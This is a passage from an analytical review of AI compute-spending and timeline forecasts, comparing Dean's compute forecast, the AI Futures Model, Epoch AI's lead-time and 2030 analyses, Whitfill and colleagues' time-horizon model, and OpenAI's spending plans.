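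Revenue influences how the forecast divides chips among companies. Meta's share of the world's compute falls from 12% to 9% because its AI revenue lags behind. xAI's share rises from 2% to 9%, with total hardware spending of around $100 billion, supported partly by "Elon Musk's backing". The leading company starts building its own data centres in late 2026, at a cost of about $90 billion, which Dean considers consistent with a revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $50 billion by then. But these are judgements about each company, and no equation connects revenue to the number of chips, so halving the projected revenue would still leave 100 million H100-equivalents in the forecast.

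The projected revenue would roughly justify the spending. If every chip in the world earned as much in 2027 as the leading company's chips, AI revenue that year would be about $900 billion. That is close to the $1 trillion spent on data centres, and Dean assumes that chips last about four years. With half as much revenue per chip, the investment would look much worse. The assumption about financing therefore depends on an assumption about the whole industry's revenue, extrapolated from one company's growth.

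### The forecast for 2026

Dean's figures for 2026 have been largely accurate, and his errors were mostly underestimates. He projected $40 billion of compute spending for the leading company. Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter, which implies about $36 billion for all of 2026 if its compute spending grows 4x a year, as Epoch AI finds. OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows 3x a year, so both companies have been increasing their spending faster than the 2.5x Dean projected for 2026.

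Revenue has grown even faster. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's run rate reached $65 billion in July 2026, according to a Financial Times figure cited in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026). Dean had expected the leading company to reach $50 billion by the end of the year.

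The cloud companies have also been able to fund their spending so far. Dean projected AI capital expenditure of nearly $1 trillion a year for 2027. The rest of his assumption will be harder to meet, now that the companies' capital spending is catching up with their cash flow.

### Where compute enters the AI Futures Model

In December 2025, Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project replaced the model they had used for AI 2027's timelines with the *AI Futures Model*, which forecasts when AI will be able to automate first coding and then all of AI research. Its main coding milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that could replace a leading project's entire coding staff.

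The forecasters estimate how much effective compute an AC needs using measurements from METR, instead of Cotra's comparisons with the brain. METR is an organisation that tests AI systems on coding tasks of different lengths. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forecasters extrapolate the growth of this horizon and guess how long it must be for an AC.

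*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forum edition of the announcement, includes a summary of the equations by a reader who had gone through them with the developers. Effective compute is again training compute multiplied by software efficiency, but the model doesn't split training compute into dollars and FLOP per dollar, so it has no dollar figure at all. Software efficiency S grows at the rate

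**dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × research taste × experiment throughput**

The parameter β sets how much harder progress becomes as software improves. Research taste is skill in choosing and interpreting experiments. Experiment throughput depends on coding labour and on the compute available for experiments. Neither can fully replace the other, so even infinite coding labour would speed up research only by a limited factor. The forecasters' 90% interval for that factor runs from 2 to 201. Compute also has diminishing returns, since multiplying it by 10 counts as multiplying it by only about 4.5 (10^0.65).

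A larger stock of chips therefore helps by allowing both larger training runs and more experiments. The model divides the stock between training, experiments and automated coders in fixed percentages. When a reader asked why the company doesn't choose the best division, as GATE's planner does, one of the developers replied that it was unclear what "best" would mean. The developer said that a company that wanted the best possible model at the end of the year should use all its chips for experiments and then switch them all to training on a certain day, which seemed unnatural.

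### Growth that slows on a schedule

The AI Futures Model takes compute and human labour as exogenous time series. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that both series grow more slowly the further ahead the model projects, which lengthens the late tail of its forecasts. The model's announcement lists limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy as reasons to expect a slowdown, possibly quite soon.

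This schedule acts as the model's spending ceiling. The model doesn't cap spending as a share of GDP, which would require adding a variable for GDP. Revenue doesn't appear in the equations either. The forecasters can account for expected revenue when they draw up the compute series, but the revenue AI earns in a simulation doesn't increase the compute available, whether AI becomes very capable by 2028 or by 2040.

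An exchange in the comments of the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* shows how much the slowdown in compute growth matters when the AC arrives later. A reader had changed a setting for how much easier each doubling of METR's time horizon is than the last. The setting was supposed to affect only the date of the AC, but the time from AC to superintelligence also rose, from 2.7 years to more than 4. One of the developers suspected that takeoff was slower because it began later, when compute was growing more slowly. He tested this by reaching nearly the same AC date in two ways, and takeoff took four years and two months both times. With the reader's setting at 0.99, the AC arrived in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044. With a longer present doubling time for the horizon, the dates were December 2039 and February 2044.

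He then noticed that these settings also change how gradually coding becomes automated, which could explain some of the effect. He still guessed that compute growth was the larger cause. If he is right, the compute series alone could add a year or more to takeoff in the slower simulations.

Human labour is the other input that costs money. The same developer thought the slowdown in labour mattered less than the slowdown in compute, which makes sense after the AC, when AI does the coding but good experiments still need chips.

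### Five years later than AI 2027

The old and new models both forecast the superhuman coder, a harder milestone than the AC. A superhuman coder makes a project as productive as if all its coders were as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each. With median settings and a time horizon that grows faster than exponentially, the AI 2027 model gives January 2027. The new model gives December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the five-year difference as follows.

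| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon | about 1 year later |
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder | about 2 years later |
| Slower growth of compute and human labour | about 1 year later |
| Experiment compute added as an input to research | about 1 year later |

The largest change concerns software research rather than spending. The old model left out diminishing returns to software research, so a team that worked twice as fast would improve its software twice as fast forever. It also overstated the effect of AI systems on research in the years before the superhuman coder, partly because of a bug.

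Only the year attributed to compute and labour comes from slower growth in inputs, and the breakdown doesn't give labour's share of it. The new model puts the superhuman coder six years after the end of 2025. Without that year the gap would be five years, so the slower input growth reduces the average growth of effective compute by roughly a sixth. The slowdown could come from energy and chip production, which the forecasters also mention, rather than from lower willingness to spend.

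The year added for experiment compute came from a change in the model's inputs, not from a lower forecast of spending. The old model treated labour as the only input to software progress, so AI that wrote code could speed up research without extra chips. The new model also requires chips for experiments, which makes its timeline forecast more sensitive to spending.

A breakdown like this also depends on the order in which the forecasters made the changes, because the changes interact. Slower compute growth, for example, matters more in a model where research needs compute. And if the time horizon grows only exponentially, the AI 2027 model gives September 2028, which reduces the total shift to three and a quarter years. So "one year" is a rough measure of the slower input series' effect, though it is one of the few such figures that forecasters have published for their own model.

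### Why software carries most of the progress

The AI Futures Project reports that software accounts for most of the progress towards AGI in most simulations. Training compute therefore accounts for less than half in those simulations, and spending accounts for even less because some of the growth in training compute comes from cheaper chips.

In a hypothetical case, training compute grows at an instantaneous rate of 100%, with 70 percentage points from spending and 30 from cheaper chips. Software efficiency grows at 150%, so effective compute grows at 250%. If spending growth halves to 35%, effective compute grows at 215%, only 14% more slowly than before.

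This leaves out the effect on experiments. Compute for the whole company grows at 65% instead of 100%. If experiment compute accounts for two thirds of the growth in research effort, software efficiency growth eventually falls by about 23%, from 150% to 115%. Effective compute then grows at 180%, which is 28% slower than at first. The indirect effect doubles the slowdown, but it builds up gradually because research continues at its existing level when compute growth slows. The smaller figure, which excludes this effect, is therefore more accurate for a milestone two or three years away.

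So spending matters less than in Cotra's model, but more than its direct share of progress suggests. Software accounts for most of the progress in this model, but much of that software progress depends on the compute a company buys.

Spending matters again during takeoff. Once AI has automated research, better research taste speeds up research, which improves taste further. In the median case, this loop is too weak to sustain itself, and each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. Ten doublings then take 26 times as long as the first. If each doubling took 30% less time than the last, as in the AI 2027 model, ten would take about 3.2 times as long as the first. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. In the rest, reaching superintelligence depends more heavily on growing compute, which the AI 2027 takeoff model left out.

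The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* states in a footnote that its model underestimates the probability of takeoffs shorter than ten years, because AI in the model does not speed up chip research, chip production or the wider economy. Lifland adjusts for this by hand, raising the chance of getting from AC to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because of these effects and because researchers with abundant AI labour could turn to work that needs less compute. Hardware responds more slowly than software, but he thinks a year might be enough to make a substantial difference. Kokotajlo also wonders whether a late takeoff should be very fast because so much compute would have accumulated by then, although compute growth slows over time in the model, which favours a slower late takeoff.

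The gap probably matters less before the AC. If the AC arrives in 2028, AI revenue from 2027 can't buy much extra compute for it, so it makes little difference whether the compute series came from a revenue forecast or a chip forecast. But if the AC arrives in the late 2030s, a decade of AI revenue could have changed the series a great deal.

### Revenue as a forecast of its own

The December announcement also contains a much simpler forecast that uses revenue and doesn't model compute. The AI Futures Project extrapolates the revenue of leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion at the time and growing 4.1x a year, until AI earns most of the world's income. In this extrapolation, revenue reaches $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031.

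The arithmetic is right. Growing from $20 billion to $100 trillion is a 5,000-fold increase, which takes ln 5,000 / ln 4.1 = 6.04 years. Counting from the end of 2025, that gives January 2032. Revenue would reach half of GWP, about $60 trillion, in 5.7 years. An error of a factor of two in the starting figure would move the date by only six months.

The result depends almost entirely on growth staying at 4.1x. In the last two rows of the table, growth starts at 4.1x (an instantaneous rate of 141%), and that rate falls by a fixed proportion each year.

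| Growth of AI revenue | Time to $100 trillion | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1x a year | 6.0 years | January 2032 |
| 3x a year | 7.8 years | autumn 2033 |
| 2x a year | 12.3 years | spring 2038 |
| 4.1x at first, rate falls 10% each year | 8.8 years | autumn 2034 |
| 4.1x at first, rate falls 20% each year | never | levels off near $23 trillion |

The forecasters concede that there is "something silly" about the method, because every earlier technology sector that grew so fast eventually levelled off. They use it anyway because AI, unlike those sectors, could in principle do everything. They add that revenue trends change all the time, and that nobody knows how much revenue would indicate AGI. On the 4.1x trend, revenue reaches $1 trillion in autumn 2028 and $10 trillion in spring 2030, so choosing one of these thresholds would give a date up to three years earlier. Kokotajlo puts some weight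 on the result but trusts it less than the model.

Revenue growth of 4.1x a year is also hard to reconcile with the project's own forecast of compute costs. Dean expects the leading company's compute cost to grow about 2.5x a year. If both rates held for six years, the company's revenue per dollar of compute would rise about 19-fold, from $0.88 in 2025 to about $17 by the end of 2031. Competing AI companies would find it hard to keep prices that far above their costs. For the revenue extrapolation to hold, compute spending would almost certainly have to grow faster than Dean expects, which would require more chips and electricity.

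### Revenue as an anchor in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moves Kokotajlo's median for the AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's forecast earlier by a similar amount, partly because of a new version of METR's time-horizon measurements. By this update, the forecasters describe the AC as the point at which a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

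In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added revenue as a further anchor for the effective compute that an AC requires, along with estimates of how much AI speeds up work at AI companies. Until then the forecasters had relied on METR's time horizons, which are a fragile basis for this. In December, Kokotajlo had already worried that METR would have to give up on longer tasks by 2027 because they cost so much to build and test. The update assumes that revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

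The best score on that index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Fourteen points correspond to revenue growth of 10^(14/15), or 8.6x a year. That is between the trends Epoch AI fits to the revenue of the two largest companies, which are 3.4x a year for OpenAI and 10x for Anthropic. Epoch AI warns that growth this fast often slows as companies get larger.

If a company with an AC would earn $1 trillion a year, revenue has to grow about 15-fold from $65 billion, which corresponds to 18 points on the index and takes 1.3 years at the current pace. If the right figure were $10 trillion, the threshold would be 33 points and 2.3 years away. A tenfold error in the revenue threshold therefore moves the date by about a year, or by 1.6 years on the 4.1x trend from December.

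In this role, revenue is evidence of how capable AI has become, but it still doesn't fund anything in the model. With an anchor of this kind, fast revenue growth can bring the AC forward by lowering the estimate of what an AC requires, while the supply of chips stays the same.

The update assumes that Anthropic's growth will slow to between 5x and 7x a year, which recent figures make plausible. Anthropic's run rate went from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, according to You and Bye. It was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July, according to figures collected by Willison. The increase from May to July corresponds to 7x a year, already at the top of the assumed range, although two months is a short period to judge by. Even with the assumed slowdown, growth would be faster than the 4.1x of the December extrapolation. If Anthropic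 alone continued at 5x from July 2026, its run rate would reach $100 trillion in early 2031, and at 7x it would do so in spring 2030, though these dates shouldn't be taken as predictions.

In December, Kokotajlo said that revenue growth of 4x or more in 2026 would be evidence for earlier dates, and growth of 2x or less would be evidence for later ones. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of about $105 billion, five times the $20 billion that the December extrapolation started from. That puts revenue about seven months ahead of the 4.1x line. The AI Futures Project nevertheless reports that its dates moved only slightly earlier in August and that it mainly became somewhat more confident in them.

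Readers of the update doubted that revenue measures capability reliably. In comments published by the AI Futures Project, one reader points out that if several companies offer models of similar quality, competition could hold revenue down however capable AI becomes. Another argues that much AI revenue in 2026 comes from trial projects at large firms and from commitments financed by the suppliers of computing themselves, so revenue could keep rising without AI becoming more useful. The first effect would make revenue understate capability and the second would make it overstate capability, so it is hard to correct for both. OpenAI's results suggest a further problem, which is that a single product can move revenue sharply while the frontier of capability advances at its usual pace. After a slow start to the year, the company's run rate rose 35% within a few weeks around the launch of a new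 model in July.

The August forecasts are also conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible. They exclude deliberate slowdowns by companies or governments, so they should be earlier than forecasts that allow for them. The AI Futures Project itself published a proposal in November 2026 to slow frontier AI by reallocating compute. Its next timelines update, from the same month, is titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, which would return the project's forecast to the date in its original scenario.

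## Models of slower spending growth: construction lead times and company forecasts

Compute growth in the AI Futures Model slows on a schedule that its forecasters chose. Two analyses from 2025 examine what could cause such a slowdown, and how large it could be, well before spending reaches any fixed share of GDP. One considers how long companies take to build data centres and chip factories, and the other uses OpenAI's forecast of its own spending.

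### Investing one step at a time

In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Epoch AI argues that investing in much larger models is risky because nobody knows what they would earn. The second phase of Colossus, xAI's data centre, already needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, and a thousandfold increase in computing would probably cost at least a thousand times more. When OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build, release a product and see what it earns before deciding on the next expansion.

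The lead time from planning a new model to deploying it determines how fast this cycle runs, and this lead time is longer for larger investments.

| What the company must do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
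| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A straight line through the midpoints rises by one year for each tenfold increase in investment, which is the figure Epoch AI uses. The slope depends heavily on the new chip factory, and without that row it falls to about nine months. The factory's 4–5 years include permits and other preparation as well as roughly three years of construction.

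GATE has adjustment costs instead of explicit waiting times, and Epoch AI itself calls the model's $25 trillion of optimal investment dubious.

### A trillion dollars of computing in 2030 or 2035

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing in 2025. It assumes this stock grows at the same rate as OpenAI's yearly compute spending, which rose 2.2-fold, from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. At that rate, the stock would grow 67-fold and reach $1 trillion in ln 67 / ln 2.2 = 5.3 years from mid-2025, or late 2030.

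Epoch AI describes the effect of lead times in words, without a formula: each tenfold increase adds a year, and the delays accumulate. Its date of about 2035 follows if the company makes one 2.2-fold expansion at a time, and each expansion takes a year plus whatever has been added to the lead time since 2025. A 2.2-fold expansion is 0.34 orders of magnitude, so each one takes about four months longer than the last. With k for the years added per tenfold increase, n expansions take

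**t = n + k × 0.34 × n² / 2**

For n = 5.3 and k = 1, this gives 5.3 + 4.9 = 10.2 years, or autumn 2035. The lead time is only 1.8 years longer at $1 trillion than at $15 billion, but the delay is much longer than that because the company waits longer at every step.

Epoch AI is itself uncertain about the one-year figure. It ends by saying that lead times could plausibly grow by "4 months instead of 8 months" per tenfold increase, although the main calculation uses a year, not 8 months. The table shows the year in which the stock reaches $1 trillion for different values of k. In the last column, the company expands tenfold at each step, with the original growth rate unchanged.

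| Added lead time per tenfold | 2.2x a year | 3x a year | 2.2x a year, tenfold steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2030 | 2029 | 2030 |
| 4 months | 2032 | 2030 | 2031 |
| 8 months | 2034 | 2031 | 2031 |
| 1 year | 2035 | 2032 | 2032 |
| 18 months | 2038 | 2034 | 2033 |

The date when spending reaches $1 trillion depends as much on the number of steps as on the lead time. Epoch AI's own example of cautious investment is growth in tenfold steps, which would bring a company to $1 trillion in 2032, three years before the headline date of 2035. The later date requires both a full extra year of lead time per tenfold increase in spending and a company that stops to check its returns after every 2.2-fold expansion.

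Companies do not seem to stop that often. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and has committed to roughly $800 billion more. If a company orders its next data centres before the last ones have earned anything, its steps overlap. Longer lead times then delay it only once, by 1.8 years, and the trillion-dollar stock again arrives in 2032.

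Growth has also been faster than the calculation allows. The formula implies that OpenAI's stock doubles in the first year and grows 1.7-fold in the second. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in OpenAI's compute spending at 3x a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year. These figures are evidence against a slowdown that began in 2025. They are weaker evidence against a later slowdown, because companies decided in 2023 or 2024 to build the very large data centres that open in 2026.

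Epoch AI expects a slowdown, but gives several reasons why it might be smaller than forecast. Better benchmarks might let investors predict what a model will earn before deployment. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, compared with the usual one to two years. Companies can also apply for permits before they have funding, and robots and AI planners might eventually shorten construction.

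The argument also applies only to a company's whole stock of computing, so the largest training run could grow faster than that stock for a while. Epoch AI thinks training compute could keep growing 5x a year for another one or two years if companies gave training a larger share of their computing. That is about right, because if the stock grows 2.2x a year, training's share has to grow 2.3x a year, and a share that starts at 10% would reach 50% in two years.

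### From compute growth to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate how slower compute growth would affect AI's abilities. They measure ability by METR's 50% time horizon, the length of software tasks that an AI system completes half the time. METR (2026) warns that a horizon of a given number of hours doesn't mean people can delegate every shorter task to an AI system, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon because it requires a higher success rate.

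From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, or 3.3x a year. OpenAI's research compute, which covers training and experiments but not serving customers, grew at nearly the same steady rate. Whitfill and colleagues connect the two trends with two equations:

**Y = F(A × C)**

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ**

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. E is the compute used for experiments. As in the AI Futures Model, a larger β makes further progress harder. The parameter λ sets the benefit of additional experiments.

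The derivation has four steps, with g for the instantaneous growth rate of each quantity.

1. Suppose 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%. The growth rates of A and C add, so g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A).
2. Dividing the second equation by A shows that g_A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This ratio settles down when its top and bottom grow equally fast, which happens when g_A = (λ / β) × g_E. If algorithms improved faster than that, A^β would outgrow E^λ and progress would slow until the rates matched. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment takes months, and they ignore it.
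3. If the company divides its research compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, C and E both grow at the rate g of the total. Then g_Y = γ × (1 + λ / β) × g.
4. Since the horizon and research compute both grew at constant rates, γ must have been constant as well. As long as it stays constant, the horizon's growth rate is a fixed multiple of compute's, and halving one halves the other.

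With their estimates of 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ / β, the multiple is 0.89. The horizon should therefore grow almost as fast as compute, as it has at OpenAI.

The fourth step depends on γ remaining constant at scales nobody has tried. Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but share the same algorithms. A single slope fits all 30 data points, explaining 91% of the variation within the groups, or 95% after correcting for models that did not use their compute efficiently. However, they estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the uncorrected line flattens at the top. They call the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

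### Delays of two to seven years

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute using OpenAI's spending forecast to 2030, which they took from a September 2025 report in The Information on the company's "$350 Billion Computing Cost Problem". They assumed that FLOP per dollar would improve at its 2018–2025 rate and that after 2030 compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute follows its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

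| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50%, if γ falls as compute grows | 7 years |

The first two rows show how much progress slows. A working month is about four weeks, so the horizon has to double twice to get from one milestone to the other. That takes 14 months on the old trend. The delay grows by two years between the two milestones, so it takes about 38 months in the slow phase, or 19 months per doubling instead of seven. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the path to them falls in this phase. The last row comes from a version fitted to the flattening in the model families. In that version a two-year delay becomes seven years, so the assumption about γ matters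 at least as much as the spending forecast.

METR's updated measurements, from January 2026, put the horizon's doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, shorter than before, so 2029 is probably too late a starting point for the comparison. Faster spending may explain part of the change. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's computing bill for training, research and internal use rose from at least $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to at least $5.9 billion a year later. If a dollar also bought 1.3 times as much computing, research compute grew about 6.4-fold. With a multiple of 0.89, the horizon would double every five months, faster than before but slower than METR's figure.

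### When AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that only compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress, so replacing every human researcher with a thousand AI researchers would not change its pace in their model. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without additional chips. They state that their results hold only if the assumption is a good approximation, or until such a feedback loop begins.

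An appendix adds human researchers to the model, which barely changes the result. It replaces E^λ with (E^(1 − α) × L^α)^λ, where L is the amount of research labour and α is its weight, which the appendix puts at about 0.67. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6x a year. If that continued, halving compute growth would cut the horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%. (With compute growing at 3.3x a year, the formula gives 42%.)

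AI labour changes it much more. Suppose AI does all the research, and the number of AI researchers a company can run rises with both its chips and the efficiency of its algorithms, so that L grows as fast as A × E. The steady growth rate of algorithms then becomes

**g_A = (λ / β) × g / (1 − α × λ / β)**

With the same estimates, g_A rises from 0.95g to 2.6g. The time horizon then grows 1.85 times as fast as it would without AI researchers, so even if compute growth halved, the horizon would eventually grow at 93% of its old rate. Its growth rate would still be proportional to compute growth, so progress would slow to a halt if the company stopped adding chips.

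The proportionality fails altogether if α × λ / β reaches 1, because each improvement then adds enough research labour to sustain the next one on a fixed stock of chips. The estimates give 0.64. With α at 0.67, λ / β would have to be about 1.5 for the product to reach 1. Neither λ nor β is known well enough to rule that out, and successive doublings of research speed get faster in 38% of the AI Futures Model's simulations. In such a case, the calculated delays apply only to milestones that come before AI takes over research. A seven-year delay to one-month tasks at 80% reliability would be hard to defend, since AI that could almost do such tasks might already be doing much of the research.

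### OpenAI's later plans

OpenAI has repeatedly raised its compute spending forecasts. In early September 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a forecast of more than $150 billion from 2025 through 2030. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans $100 billion in extra spending on reserve servers* later reported $350 billion for rented servers, plus $100 billion for reserve servers. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) put the cost of training and running models at $665 billion. By July 2026 the figure was about $750 billion, according to Quartz (2026). Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, compares a presentation from that month with the target OpenAI had announced in February.

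The table converts these totals to average growth rates. It starts from about $50 billion in 2026, the sum OpenAI had committed to, and from a third of that in 2025.

| Forecast | Total through 2030 | Average growth |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025, rented servers | $350bn | 1.5x a year |
| February 2026 | $600bn | 1.45x a year |
| Early 2026, training and running models | $665bn | 1.5x a year |
| July 2026, as reported by Quartz | $750bn | 1.6x a year |
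| July 2026, presentation | $856bn | 1.65x a year |

The total more than doubled, while average growth hardly changed. The later forecasts start from a much higher level of spending but still show growth slowing from 3x a year to about 1.5x.

These totals include the cost of serving customers, which Whitfill and colleagues' model leaves out. The early 2026 forecast can be compared more closely with the model because it lists training spending separately: $32 billion in 2026, about $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion through 2030. If the $440 billion covers 2026 to 2030, about $343 billion remains for 2028 to 2030, and spending needs to grow only 1.3x a year after 2027. With chip performance per dollar improving 1.3x a year, training compute grows 2.6x in 2027 and 1.7x a year afterwards.

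If the old trend would have reached a one-month horizon in mid-2029, and the horizon grows exactly as fast as compute, then the early-2026 forecast delays that milestone to mid-2032. Under the higher spending plans, if training gets the same share of the $856 billion and all the extra money comes after 2027, training spending grows 1.5x a year and the milestone arrives in spring 2031, still about two years later than on the old trend.

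OpenAI may not spend the full amount. Stan notes that the February figure covered compute and the July figure computing power and infrastructure, so part of the increase could come from a change in definition. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) puts expected revenue for 2026 to 2030 at $840 billion, less than the computing bill alone. *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that the investment firm Bernstein estimates OpenAI's disclosed contracts at $614 billion through 2030 if every project stays on schedule. Yearly spending under these contracts rises from $50 billion in 2026 to a peak of $184 billion in 2031, which is growth of 1.3x a year.

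However, these forecasts may show spending growth slowing too early, because a company has firm plans for the next two or three years and much vaguer ones after that. The totals in the table also rose from each forecast to the next, although Stan points out that OpenAI presented its February 2026 target as a moderation. Whitfill and colleagues call their scenario primarily illustrative, and it is better read that way than as a prediction that the industry will slow in 2028.

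### The case for growth to 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, argues that present trends will most likely continue. Training compute has grown 4x to 5x a year since 2010. At that pace, the largest training runs in 2030 would use about 10²⁹ FLOP, a thousand times as much as the largest models when the report was written, on clusters that cost about $200 billion.

Epoch AI bases its investment projection on companies' spending plans and revenue. The cost of training frontier models has risen 2x to 3x a year, and companies have planned the next generation of clusters up to 2028. AI developers' revenue was growing about 3x a year. At that rate, it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, so investors would see evidence of returns at each stage. Epoch AI thinks regulation, a recession or war could break the trend. Companies might also cut back on training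 if new models stopped improving much and most of the profit came from running existing ones.

This case and the lead-time argument differ less than the dates of 2030 and 2035 suggest. In the lead-time calculation, which adds a full year per tenfold increase, OpenAI's stock still reaches $200 billion in the second half of 2030. That would pay for the cluster in *AI in 2030*, but only if OpenAI used its entire stock for training. The two positions diverge mainly in the 2030s, when the next fivefold increase takes five years in the lead-time calculation and two in the other.

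Epoch AI's case is weaker on how $200 billion would buy a thousandfold increase in training compute. The cost of the largest clusters has grown 1.9x a year, and chip performance per dollar has improved 1.3x a year. Together these give 2.5x annual growth in compute, well short of 4x to 5x. Longer training runs supplied some of the rest, but Epoch AI expects their length to level off at a few months. Without longer runs or other efficiencies, spending on clusters would have to grow about 3.5x a year to keep training compute growing at 4.5x a year.

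Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI will take a larger share of the world's AI compute for a few years, after which continued growth would require an economic transformation. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so their combined share can grow at most fivefold. If their compute grows 3.3x a year and the world's grows 2.3x, that share would reach 100% in three to four and a half years, between 2028 and 2030.

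## The models compared: growth rates, ceilings and revenue feedback

The spending limits in these forecasts apply to different things. Epoch AI expects a few companies to reach a point where they can't keep increasing their share of the world's compute, while Cotra limits one training run to a share of GDP. The table puts the four main models on a common scale, with 2025 as the starting year. "NC" marks entries that are not comparable with the rest of their row, because they measure something other than one training run or the model has no such input. The dollar figures for the AI Futures Project come from its *Compute Forecast*.

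| | Biological anchors | Full Takeoff Model | GATE | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost modelled | Largest training run | Largest training run, as part of world spending on FLOP | World investment in AI hardware | All computing at the leading company |
| Level in 2025 | $1bn | about $0.1bn | $200bn (NC) | $16bn (NC) |
| Same, as a share of GWP | 0.0009% | 0.00008% | 0.18% (NC) | 0.014% (NC) |
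| Yearly growth factor | 1.3 | 2.1 until 2030; 2.6 after the wake-up; 1.25 once the run's share peaks | NC: an output of the model | 2.4 until 2027 (NC); no dollar figure later |
| Ceiling, share of GWP | 0.25% | 1% (3% in an older version) | None | None |
| At the ceiling | Spending grows 3% a year with the US economy | Spending grows with the world economy | Does not apply | Does not apply; compute growth slows on a schedule |
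| Where revenue enters | Nowhere | A one-time trigger, then world output | Expected future output | A separate extrapolation |

### What the conversions involve

Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years gives an annual growth factor of 2^(1/2.5), or 1.32, and Davidson's instantaneous rate of 97% gives a factor of e^0.97, or 2.64. Davidson's starting level for 2025 is $95 million, calculated by growing his $10 million run in 2022 at an instantaneous rate of 75%.

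The spending levels in the table differ by a factor of about 2,000, but most of the gap disappears when they all refer to a single training run. Dean's $16 billion covers everything the leading company does with its chips, and training takes 40% of that, or $6.4 billion. For 2024, his training figure was about four times what OpenAI spent on the final runs of released models. If the same ratio held in 2025, final runs would cost $1.6 billion in total, and a run that took half of this would cost $0.8 billion, close to Cotra's $1 billion.

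In GATE, the largest run starts at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the model's price of 10¹⁸ FLOP a year per dollar, $50 million of hardware could do this in a year. That understates the real cost, because the price assumes chips running at peak speed and, as the *GATE* paper points out, leaves out the cooling, power supply and fast connections that a large cluster needs. Across the four models, then, the first run costs between $50 million and $1 billion.

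Part of the remaining difference depends on whose prices a forecaster uses. A footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report* suggests that AI companies can get computing for about a third of what cloud customers pay, so Davidson's $4 billion training run of 2030 might cost its developer about $1 billion. At Cotra's growth rate, a threefold difference in price equals four years of spending growth.

The growth rates also move closer together. Dean projects that the leading company's spending will grow 2.4-fold a year, but that its spending on training will grow only about 1.5-fold in 2027, which is much closer to Cotra's 1.3 than to Davidson's 2.6. For the world as a whole, Davidson's growth factor is 1.25, while AI 2027's projected spending on data centres grows 1.6-fold a year from 2025 to 2027. GATE's default run has no steady growth rate to compare with these, because its planner starts by spending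 125 times what companies actually spent.

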